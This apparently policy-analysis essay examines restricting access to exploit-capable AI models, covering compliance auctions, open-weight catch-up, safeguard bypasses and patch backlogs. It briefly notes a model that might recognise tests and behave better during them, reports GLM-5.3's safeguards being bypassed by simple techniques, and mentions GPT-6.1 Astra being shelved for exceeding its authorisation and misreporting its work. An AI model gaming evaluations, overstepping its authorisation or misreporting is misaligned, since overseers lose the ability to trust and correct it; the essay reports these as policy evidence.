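3. approves all the others and pairs them at random
4. gives the reward to the more compliant model in each pair

A developer's bid is the amount it spends on making its model comply. This is an all-pay auction, because developers spend the money whether or not they win. With only a minimum score, they would have no reason to do more than just pass. The chance of a reward changes this, and the best amount to spend becomes

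b = p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z)dz

where p is the cost of just meeting the minimum, v is what the reward is worth to the developer, and F(v) is the share of competitors who value it less. F(v) is also the developer's chance of winning, because developers who value the reward more spend more.

For example, suppose p is 0.5 and the reward is worth 0.2 to a developer. If values are spread evenly, as Bornstein and colleagues assume in one of their cases, the developer has about a 55% chance of winning and spends about 0.556, or 11% more than the minimum. The extra 0.056 brings an expected reward of 0.111. The reward can also lead more developers to take part. If releasing the model were worth only 0.46, a developer would not submit it without the reward, because meeting the minimum would cost more than the release was worth. With the reward, the developer can expect a small profit.

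Bornstein and colleagues report that their auction raises developers' spending on compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with a minimum score alone. Spending 20% more need not make a model 20% safer. Both figures are roughly the largest gains, and the participation gain nearly disappears when the minimum is very cheap or very expensive to meet. The figures come from calculations with assumed values, not from the behaviour of real companies. The auction also offers developers a reward that the minimum score alone does not, so some of the improvement comes from the regulator offering more.

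The design assumes that more spending always produces a better score. To support this, Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers on increasingly balanced sets of faces. As the share from the minority group rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal error rates fell from 22.55 to 9.38. That is reasonable evidence about one kind of fairness, but weak evidence that a company can buy reliable protection against misuse of a hacking model.

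The regulator must also be able to measure compliance with a single score. In an earlier version of the paper, Bornstein and colleagues left open how the regulator would do this. They suggested that developers could give it either hosted access to their models or the weights, with audits and legal action to deter cheating. A developer could still win an undeserved reward if its model recognises tests and behaves better during them.

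The proposal allocates approval to release a model, not access to it. The regulator approves every model that meets the minimum, and no hospital, bank or security researcher bids. The proposal could therefore be part of a licensing system, but the developer or the government would still have to decide who may use a model without its safeguards.

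## How soon excluded users obtain the capability anyway

Restricting access protects others only until excluded users find a substitute, whether the gatekeeper chooses users by application, official list or auction. Much of the disagreement over access is about how long that will take. People who expect attackers to wait two years for a comparable model can reasonably support a long defender-first window, while those who expect a two-month wait will see it mainly as a burden on the defenders it leaves out. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers wait just over a year on average, but that figure is an assumption. Most of the delays measured in tests of open models in 2026 are shorter.

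### Six routes around a restriction

A rival's product can arrive within weeks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of the multi-step attack simulations run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). But GPT-5.5 also had safeguards and by default refused to write exploits. An attacker shut out by Anthropic therefore still had to get past OpenAI's safeguards, while a defender could apply to OpenAI's programme instead.

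Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer restrict who uses it. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the US export order that took Fable 5 offline, and South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* describes the shutdown as an opening for Chinese developers. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, trained specifically to find software flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, so it too had a defender-first window, though a very short one. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to the restrictions on Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools.

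A developer can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to a request for comment. Distillation may also copy some skills better than others. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is far behind American models at writing exploits. One plausible reason is that safeguards keep exploits out of the answers an imitator can collect. If so, restricting a hosted model's cyber functions also slows down imitators.

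Theft of the weights would give an attacker the model itself, without the developer's monitoring, and could happen at any time. The other two routes, unauthorized access and safeguard bypasses, are narrower. Outsiders reportedly used Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors on launch day, and US officials learned of the reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release.

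| Route | Example | What the excluded user gets | Who can still stop the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's release | GPT-5.5, in the same month as Mythos Preview | A hosted model with the rival's safeguards | The rival |
| Open weights | GLM-5.3, less than five months after Mythos Preview | A permanent copy | Nobody |
| Imitation | Alleged for GLM-5.2, unproven | A model that may lack some of the original's skills | Whoever hosts the imitation, if anyone |
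| Theft or leak of weights | Meta's language model LLaMA, announced on 24 February 2023 and leaked in early March | The model itself | Nobody |
| An approved user's access | Mythos Preview, reportedly on launch day | Hosted access until the developer notices | The developer |
| Failure of safeguards | Fable 5, within three days | Some of the blocked functions | The developer |

Excluded users gained access soonest by breaching Anthropic's own restrictions, but the company could close those breaches. GLM-5.3 took months to arrive, and nobody can withdraw its open weights. Restrictions can still be worth having if they fail for a few days, but once a comparable model is released with open weights, they lose most of their value against anyone able to run it.

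An attacker needs only one route to work. If each of the six routes had an independent 10% chance of succeeding within six months, the chance that at least one did would be about 47%. A gatekeeper that blocked one route completely would reduce this only to 41%.

### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure the delay by finding the closed model that performed about as well as a new open one, then counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many tests of general ability. It found that from January 2026 the best open models were four months behind on average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives an October 2025 estimate of around three months. These figures measure general ability, including mathematics and programming, so they do not show how soon an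 open model can break into a network.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests models' cyber ability directly. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a compiled program apart. It also tested them on attacks against simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated networks it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the networks than a model seven months older.

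The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the results are a poor guide to what a model could do against a well-protected bank. But this applies to open and closed models alike, so it matters less for the delay. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them.

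| Test | Open model | Closed models that did about as well | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best open models since January 2026 | Best closed models at the time | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
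| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models at the time | 6–7 months |
| Anthropic, exploits for a browser engine | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | Almost 5 months |

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, although its general ability was closer to that of the older GPT-5.2. The four-month figure for GLM-5.2 is more credible because two governments' tests produced similar results.

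The latest figure is Epoch AI's for cyber. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The date this implies depends on where the count starts. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in late August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare "today's" best open model, in late October, with closed models from six to seven months before, which gives March or April. That fits much better with Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 is comparable to Mythos Preview.

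The lag measured on the day an open model is released is the shortest time that excluded users wait for a capability. If a new open model comes out every three months and is five months behind closed models at release, a capability that first appears in a closed model today will reach open weights in five to eight months, depending on when the open releases fall. For a gatekeeper planning a window of restricted access, this wait matters more than the release-day lag.

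People who want to run a model privately on an ordinary computer may wait longer still. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models within a year. But anyone can cheaply rent larger machines or use a company that hosts open models. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Claude models.

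### An open model that can build exploits

AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open models would reproduce the large advance made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. At first, open models did not seem to have reproduced it. CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit. In CAISI's results, Kimi K3 scored 32%, which was better than GLM-5.2 but below the leading American models' average of about 76%.

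Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concludes that malicious actors now have access to a model with strong abilities like those of Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026) gives the figures in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 completed an exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is small enough to be chance. In a harder test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of 100 tasks, none of which GLM-5.2 or Opus 4.6 had managed.

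Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in persuading people that open weights are dangerous. But the same finding also reflects poorly on Anthropic, because it shows that the company's restriction on Mythos Preview protected people for less than five months. CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model.

Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 simulated attacks that the security company Irregular based on real incidents, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular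 had recorded for an open model.

However, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 often had an advantage in a separate test of finding flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, which sometimes gave it an early clue. A model that remembers the original program can notice what has changed, but this would not help it find a flaw that was already in the code it learned. Closed models also reconstructed code from memory, so memory inflates the scores of both GLM-5.3 and the closed models, and its effect on the delay is unclear.

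Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 per version. The researchers presented the work as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

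Someone else with $1,000 could not necessarily do the same, because Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the work, including preliminary tests and a realistic environment for the model. The attacks on the latest versions of Firefox also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired. A similar sum spent on Chrome produced no successful attack, so the open model was a substitute against Firefox but not, at that price, against Chrome.

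### Could small models already find the same flaws?

Some security researchers argue that Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview withheld little that excluded users didn't already have. AISLE, which sells AI security tools, gave small, cheap models the code containing flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models detected a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One cost $0.11 per million tokens, compared with the $25 that Anthropic charged for input to Mythos Preview. A small open model also worked out the core of a 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD.

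AISLE had isolated the relevant code first, which removed most of the search. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of the test, made the same point. The commenter also noted that the models found the flaw in all 18 cases where it was present, but reported one in 12 of the 18 cases where there was none. At that rate, a scan of 3,000 functions containing one flaw would produce about 2,000 false alarms, all of which somebody would have to check.

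AISLE then built a scanning system that does part of this work. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a test of whether six models could flag known flaws without also flagging code that had already been repaired. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blogger clearbluejar ran the system with two open models on about 50 FreeBSD files. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run suggested otherwise. This was a fairer test than showing a model only the flawed code, but someone who already knew about the flaw had still chosen the files.

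Discoveries of previously unknown flaws are better evidence. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that the company AISLE found six of 18 vulnerabilities recently disclosed in Curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Writing for AISLE, Fort argues from such public records in *Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the defensive capability was never exclusive to Mythos. A defender excluded from Project Glasswing could therefore find some serious flaws with other tools, although AISLE's results also reflect the skill of the people who built its system.

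None of this shows that the small models could turn a flaw into a working attack without help, the ability Anthropic gave as its reason for limiting Mythos Preview. This distinction supports restriction, because if defenders could already find flaws with cheap models while attackers could not yet build exploits automatically, withholding the stronger model hindered attackers more than defenders. That advantage had largely disappeared by the time GLM-5.3 appeared.

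### Why restrictions become harder to enforce

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a framework from the research organisation RAND, explains why a restriction can weaken even if nobody changes it. Once a developer has shown that a capability is possible, reproducing it gets cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Each potential user weighs this cost against what the capability is worth to them. As the cost falls, more people want the capability than the authorities are willing to allow, and somebody has to keep the rest from getting it.

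As an invented example, suppose that reproducing a capability costs $100 million at first, that this cost halves every six months, and that each halving doubles the number of untrusted groups willing to pay it. The last column gives the figures for a control that doubles the cost throughout, perhaps by making chips harder to buy.

| Months since the capability first appeared | Cost without the control, $ million | Groups willing to pay | Groups willing to pay with the control |
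|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 6 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| 12 | 25 | 40 | 20 |
| 18 | 12.5 | 80 | 40 |
| 24 | 6.25 | 160 | 80 |

If officials can track only 50 groups, they can no longer keep up after about 14 months without the control, or 20 months with it. The control doubles the cost, which gains six months whatever the starting cost. It discourages groups for whom the capability was only just worth buying. At 12 months, for example, it would raise the price from $25 million to $50 million, so a gang willing to pay $30 million would drop out, but an intelligence agency willing to pay $500 million would carry on.

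Officials could gain another six months by finding a way to monitor 100 groups. Sytsma recommends enforcement methods whose costs rise slowly as the number of people to watch grows. Investigating each group separately would not meet that standard, but having a few large cloud companies screen their customers might, since officials would not need to investigate every customer themselves.

Sytsma concludes that restrictions on a capability fail only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. Falling costs alone are therefore not enough to make restrictions fail. But export controls and similar measures may only delay the spread of a capability. Sytsma recommends using the delay to build defences and to restrict the other things an attacker needs, which may still be scarce and controllable when the models are not.

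This advice is easiest to apply to biological weapons, because an attacker still needs materials and laboratory equipment. Someone attacking software may need little more than a computer and an unpatched target, so defenders have to put much of their effort into patching. But criminals also depend on other people. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes an underground economy of payment channels, markets for hacking tools, and people who sell access to hacked networks. Police could disrupt these whichever model the criminals used, though this would affect government hackers less.

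Measuring the delay until excluded users get an equally capable model may overstate how long criminals have to wait for a useful one. Saxe thinks an open model that criminals can run in private could help them with many steps of an attack. A somewhat weaker model that nobody monitors may be more useful to them than a stronger one that might report them.

### What the delays mean for a window of several months

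Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the best available test of a defender-first window. If Z.ai kept to its two-week delay, it published the weights of GLM-5.3 around 28 August, in the 21st week after that announcement. The 12-week window that Landolt and colleagues found best for a single flaw would have closed on 30 June, about two months before the weights were published. Their 24-week window for two flaws would have lasted until 22 September. For the last three and a half weeks of that longer window, attackers would have had an open model about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits for one browser engine, while excluded defenders were still waiting for Mythos Preview.

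Some forecasts of how soon attackers would catch up were close. *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense* cites an estimate by Lee Klarich, technology chief at the security company Palo Alto Networks, that organisations had three to five months. In most of the assessments that CSIS described, China would need just under a year, which now looks too optimistic. A bank relying on those assessments would have planned to finish its repairs months too late.

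A developer can lengthen the head start by giving chosen defenders a model as soon as it can serve the model safely, rather than waiting until the public launch is ready. The America First Policy Institute estimates that internal models are about two months ahead of public ones, so defenders might gain several weeks without anyone else waiting longer.

A developer could lift a restriction when a test finds an open model equally capable, instead of on a fixed date. CAISI took 22 days from the release of GLM-5.2 to finish assessing it, and published its results for GLM-5.3 about three weeks after the weights were due. Waiting for such an assessment would therefore exclude defenders for only a few weeks longer than necessary. The developer would need to choose the test carefully, because GLM-5.3 looks almost five months behind on one test and perhaps seven months behind on another.

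The delay before excluded users catch up begins again with each newer model. The arrival of GLM-5.3 weakened the case for restricting anything at the level of Mythos Preview, but not necessarily the case for restricting Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Cyber. Members of a defenders' programme could in principle stay several months ahead by moving to each new model, as long as open developers do not catch up faster. Open developers might even fall further behind if more Chinese companies follow Moonshot and Alibaba in holding back models, but defenders cannot count on that. Since the delay is four to seven months on most tests, the most urgent repairs need to reach users within about four months of a model's first appearance.

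## Whether early access turns into protection

Early access to a dangerous model prevents an attack only if a defender fixes a flaw, and users install the fix, before attackers gain similar capabilities. If this can be done within a few months, giving defenders access first may be worth making everyone else wait. Otherwise, a developer would do better to hold the model back for much longer, or to give more defenders access so that more people can work on fixes.

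Project Glasswing is the main test so far. Its first members had a little over 20 weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3, an open model that was nearly as good at building exploits. They found a great many flaws in that time, but how many got fixed depended heavily on who owned the software.

### One flaw, from discovery to installation

Billions of devices use wolfSSL, an open-source library for encrypting connections. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it and built an exploit. Anthropic says an attacker could have used the exploit to forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity, and run a fake banking site that looked genuine to visitors.

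AI has sped up discovery more than any other step. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, cites a similar search of OpenBSD's code. About a thousand runs of Mythos Preview cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including the 27-year-old flaw.

Anthropic or one of six outside security firms must then reproduce the flaw to confirm that it is real, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the maintainers. AI has made confirmation easier too. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) describes how the model writes code to trigger a suspected flaw, runs it and tries again if nothing happens, so engineers spend less time wondering whether a finding is real. But human review was still the slowest step in November, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*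 (2026).

AI also writes patches faster than people do, though not reliably. The Internet Governance Project describes a test by Team Atlanta, which won a US government contest in automated security. The team tried ten combinations of coding tools and models on 63 real crashes. The best combinations repaired about 71% correctly, compared with about 52% a year earlier. But about 20% of the patches from even the best combinations passed every automated check and were still wrong. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, while others changed what the program did.

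Patches still need testing, which is slow. When Cloudflare let the model write some of its patches, a few fixed the original flaw but broke something else. Cloudflare knows of several security teams that now aim to have a patch running within two hours of a flaw's publication, which is impossible if the tests alone take a day.

The maintainers of wolfSSL had released a patch by 22 May 2026, but this did not yet protect the devices. A router maker, for example, has to build the new version into its own software, test it and offer an update, which the router's owner then has to install. AI has done little to speed up these steps, and Landolt and colleagues allow nine weeks for installation in their game.

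### What the members found and fixed

Mozilla's results are the clearest. It tried an early version of Mythos Preview on Firefox, and its April release, Firefox 150, fixed all 271 vulnerabilities the model identified. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 180 were rated high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla gives a high rating to flaws that ordinary browsing could trigger, whether or not anyone has a working attack, and an attacker usually has to combine several of them to get through Firefox's layers of defence.

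Outsiders cannot easily check the total, because Mozilla groups many of the flaws it finds internally under a single entry in its public security notice. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* counts only 41 entries in the notice for Firefox 150.

The repairs took a lot of work. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code. The total includes some flaws that Mozilla had found in other ways. A project with three volunteers could not have fixed this many, even with the same model.

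Firefox normally updates itself, so most users probably got the fixes soon after the release. But Ament and colleagues built attacks from fixes that had not yet reached users, which shows that even a browser that updates itself leaves its users exposed for a while.

Anthropic reports that Cloudflare, whose network protects millions of online applications, found about 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Cloudflare itself writes only that it scanned more than 50 collections of its own code and fixed what it found "where action was needed". Much of this code runs on Cloudflare's own servers, so the company can install many of the fixes itself.

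Anthropic also announced on 22 May that Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in its first month. It credited the total to itself and its partners in one place and to the partners alone in another. The second seems more likely, since Anthropic said that most of its roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds.

| Software | Found | Confirmed | Fixed | Installed | Who counted |
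|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 | 271 | No figure | Mozilla |
| Cloudflare's systems | About 2,000 | No figure | No figure | No figure | Cloudflare, reported by Anthropic |
| All partners' software, by 22 May | Over 10,000 serious flaws | No figure | No figure | No figure | Partners, added up by Anthropic |
| Open-source projects, by 2 November | 37,966 candidates | 6,009 | 629 | No figure | Anthropic; outside firms confirmed the flaws |

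The partners' count of 10,000 serious flaws may be too high. In Anthropic's separate scan of open-source projects, reviewers checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as high or critical. If the partners' count also relies on the model's ratings, and those ratings were equally accurate, about 6,000 of the 10,000 flaws would be serious. But the partners may have checked the severity themselves, in which case the count needs no correction.

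### The backlog in open-source software

Anthropic's figures for open-source software are the most detailed and the least encouraging. The May figures in the table come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
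| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. In May, Anthropic had partly attributed the low number of patches to the usual 90-day deadline, which was still some way off. That deadline had long passed by November for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had been for those flaws, about 60% of them would have remained unpatched after more than five months.

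Some of the patches must have been for later reports, which would make the unpatched share larger. But maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, which would make the share smaller. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that many reported findings turned out to be duplicates, and that the company stopped counting duplicates in November.

These figures seem to conflict with Anthropic's statement that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers have patched. If they patch two of ten flaws after two weeks and leave the other eight open for five months, the average for the patched flaws is still two weeks.

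Landolt and colleagues cite a much longer average for software companies, 63 days. Adding nine weeks for installation gives 126 days. If Z.ai kept to its schedule, Mythos Preview's first users had 143 days before it published GLM-5.3's weights. A company working at the average speed could just have finished in time if it found and confirmed the flaw within the first 17 days.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, checks Anthropic's claims against its public ledger. The ledger holds a digital fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later verify that Anthropic has not altered the details. When Garrity checked, nearly five months into the project, Anthropic reported 26,153 candidate flaws and 421 patched ones. GLM-5.3's weights came out around the same time, so attackers got a comparable open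 model when maintainers had patched fewer than 2% of the candidates.

Garrity found only 202 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger itself. Anthropic had not finished filling it in, which may explain some of the difference. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity, he found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A large part of the backlog may therefore be less dangerous than Claude's ratings suggest.

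The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complaining that members had patched almost nothing and that there was "something fishy about the data". Anthropic had a good reason to keep the details of unpatched flaws secret, but it could have published how many flaws each partner had fixed without helping attackers much.

### Too few people to make the repairs

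Several maintainers told Anthropic they could not keep up, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so they had time to design patches. They were already dealing with many poor bug reports written with AI. Even a careful report takes time to check. According to Garrity, Curl's developers received five findings from Mythos, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

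Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for this. Maintainers learn of a flaw sooner this way, but they have to check it themselves. They had replied to about 71% of all reports by November.

Businesses repair their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, using the generally available model Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to companies working on their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a coordinated process for disclosing flaws. It did not report how severe the vulnerabilities were, so they may have been easier to fix than the open-source flaws.

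This supports giving early access to large software owners, who have the staff and know their own code. The Internet Governance Project argues that Glasswing's value comes partly from this knowledge, since Apple can judge whether a patch to its operating system is safe far better than any outsider can. But for volunteer projects, paying people to check reports and write patches would probably protect users more than another scan. In June Anthropic planned to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. It had already partnered with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project, to help maintainers process reports.

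Repairs can also lose their value if developers keep adding new flaws. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders can now find all of Firefox's defects, but concedes that this might not hold if AI-written code becomes too complex for people to understand. Cloudflare says that AI has helped its developers ship code faster, but its security team has not sped up as much.

### Defenders who were left out

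Glasswing's June expansion added members from industries such as water and healthcare, which Anthropic acknowledged had been poorly represented at first. Many of the new members were vendors, whose repairs also protect their customers.

A hospital that has never heard of Glasswing can benefit from such a repair if it installs the update. But a vendor will not look for mistakes in how the hospital set up its network, or in a booking system its staff wrote years ago. A hospital outside the programme had to find those flaws with weaker models.

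Most of the world's governments and companies were not members either. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a list of 14 countries with new members, all friendly to the United States. The list includes Canada, India, Japan and eight European countries, but no country in Africa or Latin America. It may be incomplete, since Anthropic said there were more than 15 countries. Ten days after the expansion, the US export order interrupted foreign members' access to Mythos 5.

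Small firms waited until August for scans through Claude Security, and independent researchers waited until October for direct access to Mythos. By October, GLM-5.3, an open model at the level of Mythos Preview, had been public for more than a month, so the researchers had no head start over attackers at that level of capability. They may have had one with the newer version of Mythos they received.

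### Measuring the benefit

Nobody has compared Glasswing's members with similar organisations that lacked access. A simple comparison would mislead, because the members already had some of the best security teams in the world. Suppose members cut their average time to get a fix installed from 40 days to 20, while other organisations went from 70 days to 55. Members would then be 35 days faster, but they were already 30 days faster before the programme began, so early access would explain at most five days of the gap.

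Organisations got access at different times, which allows a better comparison. Researchers could match those that joined in June with similar ones that joined only in October, and see which group fixed its flaws sooner in the months between. The result could still be biased if Anthropic admitted the best-prepared organisations first.

It is also unclear how many of the flaws defenders would have found anyway. Mozilla had already fixed 22 vulnerabilities with the help of Opus 4.6, which was generally available. Cloudflare reports that other leading models found a fair number of the same bugs as Mythos Preview, but usually failed to combine them into a working attack. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

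Prevented attacks are even harder to count. If nobody ever uses the wolfSSL flaw against a bank's customers, the patch may have stopped an attacker, or no attacker may have found the flaw. Even if attacks increase, there might have been more without the programme.

Researchers could estimate part of this by giving GLM-5.3 the old, unpatched versions of the members' software. Attackers could now use any flaws that it found and could exploit. If users installed fixes for most of these flaws before the end of August, the head start protected them from a real danger. The test would have to exclude flaws whose published reports might be in GLM-5.3's training data.

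To measure the effect on ordinary users, researchers would need the following data for members and comparable non-members:

- the dates on which someone found, confirmed, reported and patched each flaw
- the share of affected systems that had the patch after 30, 60 and 90 days
- the date of the first known attack using the flaw, if there was one
- the number of staff who worked on the repairs

Software companies already have some of this data. Mozilla's *Firefox Application Update Out Of Date Dashboard* tracks how many browsers are running old versions, using a sample of about 1% of those that send Mozilla usage data. A library such as wolfSSL is much harder to track because it is built into other companies' products, so the device makers would have to supply the figures.

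## Whether the company's commercial interest distorts the restriction

How much defenders gain from early access depends on who gets it and for how long. The company decides both, and its commercial interest can distort the decision. It may release a model too early if it fears a rival, or, if it profits from scarcity, restrict the model for too long or deny access to customers who should have it.

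### The fear of being second

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preprint that has not gone through peer review, describes a game between two companies that must each decide when to release a model. The longer a company works on its model, the better the model gets and the less harm it does, but waiting also postpones income. A company that releases at time t earns

e^(−rt) × v(t) × s

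where r is the discount rate, v(t) is the model's value to customers at that stage, and s is the company's market share. In Qi's numerical example, the first company to release gets 70% of the market and the second gets 30%.

A company with no competitors would release its model at time 2.40 (in arbitrary units), when quality has reached about 91% of its maximum. Two competitors would not both wait that long. If both planned to release at 2.40, each would get half the market, but either could take 70% by releasing slightly earlier. The other would then want to release earlier still. They would keep choosing earlier dates until being first with a poor model was worth no more than being second with a good one, which happens at 0.38, when quality is only about 32% of its maximum.

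A tax equal to the harm a model does would make companies take that harm into account, but it moves the release only to 0.78. The tax makes a poor model less profitable, but the first company to release still gets 70% of the remaining profit, so each still wants to release just before the other.

| Rule | Release time | Quality | Society's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 32% | −0.587 |
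| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 54% | 0.109 |
| Binding promise by both companies | 2.40 | 91% | 0.702 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 93% | 0.705 |

The tax achieves 54% of the possible welfare gain with less than a fifth of the extra waiting time, because harm falls fastest at the start. Qi recommends combining the tax with a minimum standard, which neither company can get around by releasing first.

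A binding promise by both companies works almost as well as the standard, so nearly all the loss in this example comes from the race. If only one company made the promise, its rival would get 70% of the market. Qi notes that when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing.

The game assumes that a better model does less harm. This is reasonable for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because it exceeded its authorisation and misreported its work. But the assumption is wrong for a model that is dangerous because it is good at writing exploits. Delaying release makes such a model safer only if its developer strengthens the safeguards or defenders repair their software in the meantime. A minimum standard would therefore have to measure the safeguards instead of the model's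 ability.

Qi also claims that a compulsory wait between finishing a model and releasing it would backfire, because companies would stop development sooner to start the wait earlier. That would be an argument against government reviews such as the voluntary 30-day one in the United States. But the claim doesn't seem to follow from Qi's formulas. A fixed wait reduces the value of being first and of being second by the same proportion, so companies should finish their models when they would have anyway and release them later.

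More competitors make the race worse. If a third company joined and the two later ones split the remaining 30%, the release would come at about 0.17 instead of 0.38 under Qi's formulas. Competition also shortens staged releases, since a company that serves only a few users loses market share while it learns about the risks.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Qi points out that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released major models between 12 and 24 November 2025. That fits the game, but companies that buy similar chips and follow the same research might finish at similar times anyway. Anthropic sold Fable 5 a week after it said that nobody had yet built good enough safeguards. That also looks like a response to competition, though the safeguards may have been ready by then.

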